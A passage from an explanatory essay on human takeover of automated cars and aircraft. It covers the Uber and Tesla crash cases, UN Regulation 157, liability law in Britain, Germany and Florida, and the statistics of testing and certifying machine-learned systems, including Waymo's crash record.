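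The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, less than a tenth of an average takeover time. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have foreseen it. Uber required operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The company recorded them on video but rarely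 checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash.

Uber later brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is Uber's own assessment of how the software would have handled an accident its engineers had already studied in detail.

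### Can a car keep its driver's attention?

An ordinary driver has no employer to monitor him, so the car has to. Older systems sense whether his hands are turning the wheel slightly. Newer ones use a camera, usually with machine-learned software, to track his eyes and head. Cummings told Physics Today that cars that rely on a driver to intervene need a way to detect whether he could do so in time.

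Like Air-Guardian's eye tracker, a camera shows where someone is looking but not what he has understood. Its warning may also come too late to help in the emergency itself. In Tempe, a warning triggered after five seconds of looking away would have come at about the time the operator looked up anyway. But she had been looking away for long periods throughout the trip, so earlier warnings might have changed her behaviour before the car reached Herzberg. If she had ignored them, the car could have stopped the test.

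American regulators have found that carmakers often do this badly. NHTSA analysed 467 crashes in a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the car hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it or reduce the impact. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system they could use so freely. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks, but more crashes followed, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes were adequate. In October 2025, it began another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the more capable Full Self-Driving feature had run red lights and entered the wrong lane.

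These findings show that many drivers weren't ready when they had to take over. They don't establish that the cars crash more often than others, because NHTSA did not compare these trips with similar ones driven by hand. The problem extends beyond Tesla. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated systems and found 11 poor and only one acceptable.

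A UN regulation on supervised driver assistance treats these systems as SAE Level 2 and forbids them to reduce the driver's control over the car or make the road less safe. The driver generally remains liable. Carmakers can therefore sell a feature that does nearly all the driving while relying on the driver to correct it within seconds, which is close to what Uber asked of its operator.

### A request, ten seconds and a stop

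UN Regulation 157 takes the opposite approach for Level 3 cars, in which the driver may stop watching the road. It covers automated lane keeping systems. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes them as being in "primary control" on motorway-type roads. These systems typically combine machine-learned perception with conventional rules for handing over control. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN (2020). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* gives the original maximum speed as 60 km/h. An amendment later raised it to 130 km/h.

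The car must continually check that the driver is available, for instance from his blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it can't confirm this, it warns him and then asks him to take over. It also asks him to take over when it is about to leave its operating domain or detects a fault. According to UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, the car must immediately suspend any film or other distraction on its built-in displays when it makes this request. This doesn't stop him from looking at his own phone, which was the problem in Tempe.

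The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. If the driver hasn't done so after at least ten seconds, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally in its lane. A severe fault can trigger the manoeuvre sooner. The car is designed to brake no harder than 4 metres per second every second, about half of full braking, so that traffic behind has time to react.

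At 60 km/h, the car travels about 200 metres during the ten seconds and the stop. At 110 km/h it travels about 420 metres, and at 130 km/h about 520. The car can allow for this when its map shows that the motorway is ending, but its sensors can't detect every obstacle that far ahead. The regulation therefore requires the car to deal with an imminent collision itself, by emergency braking or, if it is able to, by swerving, rather than leave the emergency to the human as Uber's car did.

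Ten seconds would be too short for some of Eriksson and Stanton's participants. But if a driver responds too slowly under Regulation 157, the car stops, which avoids a collision unless another vehicle hits it from behind. The greater danger may be a driver who takes the wheel quickly, before he has worked out what is happening. A mandatory minimum waiting time doesn't guarantee that he will use it to understand the road.

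Few drivers have used such a system. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. In January 2026, the German press reported that Mercedes would leave the feature out of its revised S-Class because demand was low and the equipment was expensive. China had approved two Level 3 models for limited trials in December 2025. Supervised systems, which have weaker protection against inattention, are spreading to far more cars and becoming the usual arrangement.

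### Should automation ever give up?

Rushby thinks that automation should hand over control as formally as human pilots do, never abruptly leaving the pilot with a difficult problem. It has to keep flying until the pilot confirms that she has the controls, so it must be able to cope with inconsistent data and situations that its designers did not foresee.

Air France 447 is his main example. The remedy for lost speed readings is to hold pitch and thrust. A computer can do this too, because it measures pitch with gyroscopes, which don't depend on the blocked probes. The first speed reading recovered after 29 seconds, and all of them within about a minute. Software that kept the aircraft steady for that minute and alerted the crew that the speeds were unreliable might well have prevented the accident.

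Automation might sometimes do better than a crew. In 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 lost all its hydraulic controls, and the pilots steered it to Sioux City, Iowa, by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived the crash landing. Six years later, NASA landed a similar airliner using conventional software that controlled it with only the engines.

The case against Rushby's proposal is that a system acting on false information may do more harm by staying in control than by handing it back. On Qantas Flight 72, the computers treated false readings as true and pushed the nose down while the captain was trying to pull it up. A rule that automation must keep flying would not have helped there, and it would have been dangerous if it had made the computers harder to disconnect. On Flight 447, by contrast, the computers had detected that the speed readings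 were unreliable, and there was a safe response that did not depend on those readings.

Automation should therefore keep control only if it has a fallback that doesn't depend on the suspect data, and a pilot who deliberately takes over should always get the controls. Even a fallback such as holding pitch and thrust, which is sensible in cruise, could be fatal close to a mountain. Machine-learned automation would also need a separate monitor to trigger the fallback.

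Rushby admits that his idea lies outside usual certification concepts, and he warns that it must not become a "getout" or a trap. A manufacturer might use the last-resort mode as an excuse for weak main automation, or the mode might switch on by mistake and take over a healthy aircraft. Designers could reduce the second danger by letting the mode do very little, such as holding the aircraft level until somebody responds.

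A car has an easier fallback, because it can slow down before its software has identified exactly what is wrong. When Uber's software was switching between classifications 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg. Braking at 3 metres per second every second, less than half the system's maximum, would have stopped it in 67 metres. A car that slowed like this for every object it had trouble classifying would be tiresome to ride in, and drivers behind it would sometimes have to brake. But those drivers would have much longer to react than if the car made an emergency stop only after identifying the object.

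## Who has the final say in law, and who answers for the outcome?

When automation hands back control, the human is usually legally responsible for the outcome, even with only a second or two left to act. Aviation law puts one pilot in charge of the whole flight. Road law has traditionally put the driver in charge of the whole trip, though Britain and Germany are changing this for self-driving cars.

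### What a pilot's final authority covers

The main US rule, 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, she may break any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires. The FAA can ask her for a written report afterwards. ICAO's Annex 2, the international rules of the air, also gives her final authority and lets her depart from the rules when safety makes that absolutely necessary.

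A captain with smoke in the cabin could legally turn towards a short runway before a controller cleared her to. An AI copilot that recommended a different airport would have no legal authority to stop her.

This authority is mainly over people. The US airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) give the captain authority "without limitation" over the other crew members, but neither they nor 91.3 mention the aircraft's software. The duty to follow TCAS fits the captain's authority fairly well, because she may still refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. Airbus's hard limits fit less well, because the captain of Qantas Flight 72 had final authority in law while the computers did not respond to his stick. Regulators had accepted those limits when they certified the aircraft, so in effect they had decided years earlier that the computers would override the captain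 in such a case.

Being directly responsible for a flight doesn't make the pilot liable for everything. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, although the captain had final authority throughout.

### The Benavides case

In a supervised car, the driver has to watch the road and is responsible for the driving. The Florida case *Benavides v. Tesla* tested whether the manufacturer is also responsible.

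On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo while Autopilot, which relies on machine-learned vision, steered. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car limited itself to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h). Then he dropped his phone and bent down to get it.

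The Tesla detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed an alert. The car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

The alert came when the car was 46 metres from the Tahoe, too late to stop, because even full braking at that instant would have taken about 48 metres. But McGee could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at that speed. He accepted that driving safely was his job, even with Autopilot on.

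Tesla also had reason to expect the problem. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued using Autopilot. He had one strikeout earlier on the final trip. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to Autopilot.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. McGee had settled separately, according to Fortune (2025).

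An earlier jury had cleared Tesla after a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a third-party victim. A driver's admission of fault is a weaker defense for Tesla against a claim by someone who was standing at the roadside and had never agreed to Autopilot's terms.

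The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a geofence to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. It also warns that braking for objects beside the lane would cause more false activations.

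The warning about braking is reasonable, but the Chamber's case against a geofence is weaker. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and the car already had enough information about the road to cap its speed. Cadillac had been selling a system with both a geofence and a driver-facing camera since 2017.

Causation is harder for the plaintiffs to prove. Missy Cummings, one of their experts, conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. He might have looked up sooner if the car had drifted when he let go of the wheel, but nobody can establish that now.

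Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

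The Chamber calls such liability an "innovation tax". An association of plaintiffs' lawyers disagrees, saying that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

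### When the car does the driving

Britain plans to stop holding the person in the driver's seat responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls that person the "user-in-charge", meaning someone who is in a position to take control of an authorised car but is not controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge commits no offence if the car then speeds or runs a red light, but is still responsible for matters such as being drunk, unpaid tolls and where the car is left parked.

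The immunity continues after a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the Act) until the time allowed for taking over runs out. The Act also covers a user who takes the wheel just before a crash when the car has created the danger. He is not guilty unless his own driving fell below what could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A court could therefore consider that he had only two seconds. But he has to prove that he was the user-in-charge and that the time had not run out, so he may depend on the car's records.

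These provisions concern criminal liability. For compensation, a 2018 Act makes the car's insurer pay the victim first and then lets it claim against whoever was responsible. A car with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to oversee its journey.

Drivers don't have this immunity yet. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* reports that the government aims to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. A further consultation is due around the end of 2026, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

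Rules on advertising have come sooner. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) reserves words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised or listed vehicles. It does not reserve "Autopilot", but a separate offence covers any marketing likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

Germany took a more cautious approach in 2017. Under the road traffic law published by juris, someone who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the car still counts as the driver, even when he isn't steering. According to a Bundestag report, he may turn away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. He must take over when the system prompts him to, or when he should recognize from obvious circumstances that it can no longer be used as intended.

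In German law, "without delay" generally means without culpable delay, so a driver who needs four seconds to understand the road is not automatically at fault. The duty to notice obvious circumstances is harder to meet. If the car drives into roadworks without asking the driver to take over, a court may have to decide whether he should have noticed them while lawfully reading his email.

In Germany, victims can claim compensation without waiting for blame to be settled. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even when not at fault, and the driver is liable if at fault, according to a 2026 research paper for the Bundestag. Under the law on driverless cars, introduced in 2021, the car has no driver.

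The table compares how the rules would probably treat a person who gets two seconds' notice before a crash.

| | Would he be at fault for not reacting in time? | Who would compensate the victim? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised car in Florida | Probably, if he would have seen the danger by watching the road | The driver, and the manufacturer if the car was defective |
| User-in-charge in Britain (planned) | No, if the time allowed had not run out | The insurer first |
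| Automated function with a driver in Germany | Only if he delayed culpably or missed obvious signs | The keeper, and the driver if he was at fault |

### The EU AI Act's limited reach

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding their output and stopping them safely. But the Act leaves aircraft and cars almost entirely to their own sector laws, so Article 14 does not apply directly to an airliner's AI copilot or a car's emergency brake. The European Commission must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes AI rules under those laws. The EU's aviation safety agency is also preparing its own AI rules.

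Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, objects that laws such as the AI Act require a human to be present without ensuring that the human is capable of oversight. The criticism is a little unfair to Article 14, which mentions automation bias and requires systems to be designed for oversight, but no design can give a person enough time to think in a two-second emergency.

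### Blame without control

A human operator can take the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Htin's example is the Tempe collision. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. Prosecutors did charge the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2023 and received three years' probation.

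The example is imperfect because an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. The crew in the first Boeing 737 MAX crash fit Elish's idea better, since nobody had told them MCAS existed.

Htin would judge such cases with a formula from American negligence law. A party is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver-facing camera costs $50 a car and would prevent one death for every 100,000 cars. If a court values a death at $10 million, the camera prevents $100 of expected harm per car, so leaving it out is careless. A driver with two seconds to react may have no effective precaution left, so a court using the formula would look to earlier decisions, such as the driver's decision to pick up his phone and the carmaker's decision to leave out the camera.

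Machine learning makes the formula harder to apply, because even the developers may be unable to explain why a network failed. Htin proposes that courts presume negligence after an unexplained accident unless the developer followed a recognised standard. That would help victims, but it depends on good standards, and the aviation industry still has no agreed document for testing how crews react to failures.

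### Should the human keep the last word?

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union with more than 79,000 American and Canadian members, wants automation to support pilots and never replace them. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, calls two well-trained and rested pilots the most important safety feature on any airline flight in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*. The union has jobs to protect, but flights such as Qantas 32 support its view for emergencies in which the crew has time to work through the problem.

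A second pilot helps much less when there are only two seconds to act. The union's position doesn't rule out a machine that acts alone in that time, since both pilots would still be in the cockpit. But even if the law calls the captain the final authority then, it should not blame her for what the machine does.

Matthew George, chief executive of Merlin Labs, a company developing an AI pilot, told CNN that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. Even if that figure is right, it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. Suppose human error causes 80 out of 100 accidents, and pilots prevent another 200 that equipment failures would have caused. Removing the pilots would then avoid 80 accidents and add 200, unless the AI could also deal with the failures.

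George himself says that pilotless passenger flights are a long way off. On the test flight that CNN joined, the system turned to a new course only after the pilot said "Authorize". Waiting for spoken approval suits a change of course, but just saying the word could take up half of a two-second emergency.

In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the authority to make it. Yi wants regulators and operators to specify which decisions a machine may make, which need human confirmation, and which emergency decisions it may make alone, with human review afterwards. A last-second pull-up clearly belongs in the third group.

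Yi also says that a person can be formally responsible without having the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. He therefore wants accountability to extend to designers, manufacturers, operators and regulators. These parties could blame each other while the victim waits for compensation, a risk the British and German laws reduce by naming who pays first. Similarly, the Montreal Convention of 1999 requires international airlines to compensate injured passengers and the families of those killed, up to a set limit, without proof that the crew or the aircraft was at fault.

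## How much testing justifies giving the AI more authority?

Before regulators let a machine make an emergency decision alone, they need evidence that it will decide well. Even a very long test without a failure provides less of this evidence than most people expect.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability *p* each time it runs, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would produce that result less than 5% of the time, and the highest value left is about 3/*n*. So after 1,000 trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the system fails less than 3 times in 1,000.

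Aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. Rushby puts the practical limit of testing at about 100,000 hours. That many hours without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 30,000 times the limit.

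Cars have a similar problem. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

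Tests of a system that acts only in emergencies should measure failures per emergency, not per mile or hour. Because emergencies are rare, an automatic brake that never worked would still get through nearly every journey without a failure. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a real emergency occurred in 1 of 100,000 operations, and the human failed in 30% of emergencies in the fast task and 3% in the slow one. The table shows how much failure-free experience each claim needs.

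| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free experience needed |
|---|---|
| The AI fails in less than 30% of emergencies | 9 emergencies, or about 900,000 operations |
| The AI fails in less than 3% of emergencies | 99 emergencies, or about 9.9 million operations |
| A car kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion flight hours |

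It is therefore much easier to show that an AI is better than a person at tasks people do badly. That favours giving it authority in fast tasks first, though its developers also have to test for false activations. These tests are quicker because they use ordinary operations. If 10,000 operations passed without a false alarm, that would rule out a false-alarm rate of 3 in 10,000, a rate at which the human should keep the decision in the fast task.

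A single failure in testing raises the number of emergencies required from 9 to 14, or from 99 to 157. Systems in service have often handled very few real emergencies. Garmin's Autoland has made one successful emergency landing in service, and on that evidence alone its failure rate could be as high as 95%. Garmin also had evidence from its test flights. A company can stage 99 emergencies in a few weeks, but it then has to show that they are enough like real ones.

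### What assurance adds to testing

Regulators approve conventional aircraft software without three billion hours of testing because they also have reasons to think that it contains no dangerous faults. Reviewers check that its requirements are right, that each piece of code meets a requirement and that the tests cover all of it. Rushby expresses the resulting confidence as a probability *P* that the software is fault-free. If it does have a fault, it fails with probability *p* in each hour. Its chance of surviving *n* hours is then

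*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Fault-free software never fails, however long it runs, so the first term does not shrink. The second term is the chance that the software is faulty but has not yet failed.

Suppose reviewers are 90% sure that a system is fault-free, and that a faulty one would fail once in 100,000 hours on average. The chance that the system survives 100,000 hours of testing is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 94%. If it survives, *P*, the probability that it is fault-free, rises to 0.9 / 0.937, or about 96%. The chance that it will survive the next billion hours is roughly the same.

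Someone who started with no view about the failure rate would conclude much less from the same test. If they considered all rates equally likely before the test, they would estimate about a 50% chance of another 100,000 hours without a failure, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion.

Testing does little to rule out rarer faults. If a faulty system would fail only once in 10 million hours, surviving 100,000 hours raises *P* from 90% to 90.1%. Yet over a billion hours, such a fault would cause about 100 failures. Testers would almost certainly miss it, so the reviewers have to find it.

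Rushby points out that a 90% chance isn't enough either, because one in ten aircraft types approved on that basis would probably have a fault. He therefore also wants confidence that a faulty system would survive for a while. Researchers at City, University of London have worked out the most pessimistic possible assumption about *p*. Even on that assumption, a faulty system has a reasonable chance of surviving ten times as long as it has already run if *P* is above 0.9.

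This allows approval in stages. Flight tests provide the evidence for the first few months of service with only a few aircraft, and those months provide the evidence for the next period with more aircraft. If each stage adds up to ten times the hours already flown, a fleet could go from 100,000 hours to a billion in four stages. However, the early passengers bear more of the risk, and the method works only if the authorities react to the first failure. They grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after batteries overheated on two aircraft, although nobody had died. But they let the 737 MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash, and the second crash followed less than five months later.

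### Why *P* is hard to justify for a learned system

To find a fault, a reviewer has to know what the system should have done. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network on examples instead. In the usual review of a machine-learned system, reviewers therefore have little to check the system against, and Rushby adds that they can't read the design either. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which examines the gaps in existing aviation standards, starts from the position that these standards can't be used reliably for such systems.

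A small learned part inside a conventional system can be an exception. Neogi and colleagues describe an automated copilot that learned how early a pilot wanted a warning about an unreliable sensor. The researchers could still prove that the whole system met each of its requirements, presumably because the learned part controlled so little. But in a related experiment, they had trouble deciding when training was finished. They ran 50 trials, saw the copilot's preferences settle after about 35, and stopped. Neogi and colleagues call the decision to stop "more an art than a science", and different starting values might have led to a different result.

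Another approach is to trust the network only when its current input resembles its training data. Rushby suggests that a second learned system could make this comparison and also check that the network's output changes smoothly. If a car's network identifies an object as a stop sign, then a birdcage, then a stop sign again, the birdcage is probably a mistake. He admits he had no evidence that this works. It also seems weakest in emergencies, which are likely to look unlike the training data. The check could then flag the network as unreliable, but the car would still need a fallback. Checking the system's actions with a simple run-time monitor avoids some of these problems because the monitor has its own requirements.

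A retrained network may have faults that the old one didn't, so strictly speaking, its failure-free record starts again from zero.

### Searching for failures in simulation

No single test is enough, so developers usually start with tests in which nobody can get hurt and move towards real operation. Simulation comes first because it is cheap. But if a collision-avoidance system fails in one encounter in a million, a developer has to simulate about 100 million encounters to study 100 failures. Mykel Kochenderfer told Stanford HAI that developers often run huge numbers of simulations before finding even one failure, although they need a good collection of failures to identify the causes and estimate the failure rate.

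His laboratory uses AI to search more efficiently. In one of its methods, adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls everything around the system under test, such as the other aircraft's turns and the errors in the sensors. The researchers reward the algorithm for causing a collision, and reward it more if the events leading to the collision are likely in reality. The algorithm learns to find the most likely ways for the system to fail.

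Developers can estimate the real failure rate from a biased search if they correct for the bias. Suppose the simulator produces a dangerous type of encounter 1,000 times as often as real traffic does. The developer then needs only 100,000 runs to see 100 failures, and counts each as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is still one in a million. But if half of all real failures come from another type of encounter that the search rarely tries, the estimate will probably be about half the true rate.

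The simulator also has to resemble the real world. Kochenderfer says that developers may grossly underestimate or overestimate a system's safety if their model is unrealistic, and that they can never be sure the model is complete. He therefore treats simulation as part of the argument for safety, not as proof.

### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection, in which testers deliberately feed the system a false reading or disable a component, can support much stronger claims than waiting for faults to happen. Suppose airspeed probes ice over once in a million flight hours. If the system handles 3,000 simulated blockages without a failure, it probably mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000. Catastrophes from this cause should then happen less than once in a billion hours, a rate too low for any flight test to establish directly.

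The calculation depends on knowing how often the fault occurs and on simulating a wide enough range of faults. It also covers only faults that someone has thought of. Boeing, for instance, never simulated the sensor failure that set off MCAS on the 737 MAX.

Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents that pilots kept from becoming catastrophes. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. If designers did not foresee that many faults when writing checklists, they would probably leave a similar share out of their tests. One research team that Neogi and colleagues describe concluded that mathematical analysis also gives no assurance about scenarios missing from the model. The team developed a method for finding missing scenarios, but no method can show that all of them have been found.

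### Adding people, then a real vehicle

If the safety of the design depends on the pilot noticing a failure, developers also have to test whether pilots notice it. Neogi and colleagues recommend simulator trials with pilots where experience doesn't show how crews will react. They also say designers may be unable to count on a pilot who has too little time, doesn't know what is going on or is out of practice.

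These trials are usually small. Even if 24 pilots all respond correctly, up to about 12% of pilots might still fail. Computer models of the crew can cover more cases. In one such model of drone deliveries, a failing battery would eventually leave a drone without enough energy to finish its flight. None of the monitoring methods caught every failing battery without false alarms. Overloaded people and software also postponed their checks until it was too late.

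A developer can then move on to a real vehicle. *The Right Stuff for AI*, by O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, proposes testing AI in a similar way to new military aircraft. Military testers explore an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres it can safely fly. They begin in the middle, where they trust their models most. After taxiing tests, the first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit around the airfield and a landing. The testers then move outwards in small steps, and their findings set the limits for ordinary pilots.

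Testers of an emergency system could begin with one simulated engine failure in daylight, high above a runway, with a safety pilot ready to take over. Later flights could add cloud, then a shorter runway, then a faulty sensor. Each successful test would support allowing the system to be used under those conditions, but not under harder ones.

The method relies on an aircraft behaving much the same after a small change in conditions. If vibration increases slightly as speed rises, testers can stop before it becomes dangerous. But a neural network can give good advice in two similar situations and bad advice in one between them, as the early ACAS Xu networks did. O'Connor accepts that an AI's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that a system that keeps learning may change its own envelope. Testers can still use small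 steps to limit the harm from each surprise, but they can't assume that everything inside the tested boundary is safe.

Tests on a track can quickly expose a bad system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assessed the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system demonstrated 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown situations that were dangerous for the system.

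A system that crashes every 330 miles on average would have less than a 5% chance of completing 1,000 miles without a crash. But a system that passed this test could still be anything from excellent to hundreds of times more likely to crash than a person. Independent testers can therefore keep a bad system off the road on a modest budget, while showing that a system is good takes years.

### Release in small steps

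Kochenderfer recommends a limited release after the tests. His example is Waymo, which concentrated on places such as San Francisco and expanded as it gained experience. What a company learns on the road also helps it improve its simulations. Neogi and colleagues expect a similarly gradual expansion in aviation of operations in which a few people oversee many aircraft. The FAA already allows some of these with small drones, case by case, and riskier ones would follow as confidence grew.

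A limited release is useful only if somebody outside the company can see the results. In the United States, carmakers have to report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, but not how far the cars have travelled. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) describe how they got crash rates from these reports. They cut 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and removed another 241, for example because the car wasn't on a public road. Then they read the descriptions of the other 736, many partly blacked out, and judged that 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have reported them to the police.

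Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage. They say that this method can't keep up with the growing number of cars. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the data are not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### What does Waymo's record show?

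Waymo has the largest published record of any driverless car company. Its cars use machine-learned software extensively, so its record is direct evidence about learned systems. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by a Waymo team led by Kristofer Kusano. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The benchmark was the crash rate in police records for people driving similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, serious injuries or airbags. The biggest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96% less frequent.

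Waymo has since updated the figures to June 2026, using the same methods but without a new peer review. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. They had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would have had about 58. The results have been fairly stable as the company has grown. An earlier study, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles.

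Waymo's researchers chose the methods, so the independent IIHS study is a useful check. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reported crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, but they were far from certain about particular types of crash.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
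| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Hitting or being hit by a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |

The two studies use very different benchmarks for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 crashes with injuries per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Waymo's is higher partly because it includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS study covers the whole urban area and makes neither adjustment. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries in San Francisco was still 76% below the IIHS benchmark, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark.

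Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody in them when they crashed. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, have fallen by about as much. Both benchmarks also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of replacing today's drivers, but Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a higher standard by requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers.

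Deaths are harder to assess. Human drivers in the IIHS data were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about one over their 50 million miles, with about a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo's total of 271 million miles is now close to Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Counting that death, which Waymo's car did nothing to cause, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

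### Why the record says little about rare emergencies
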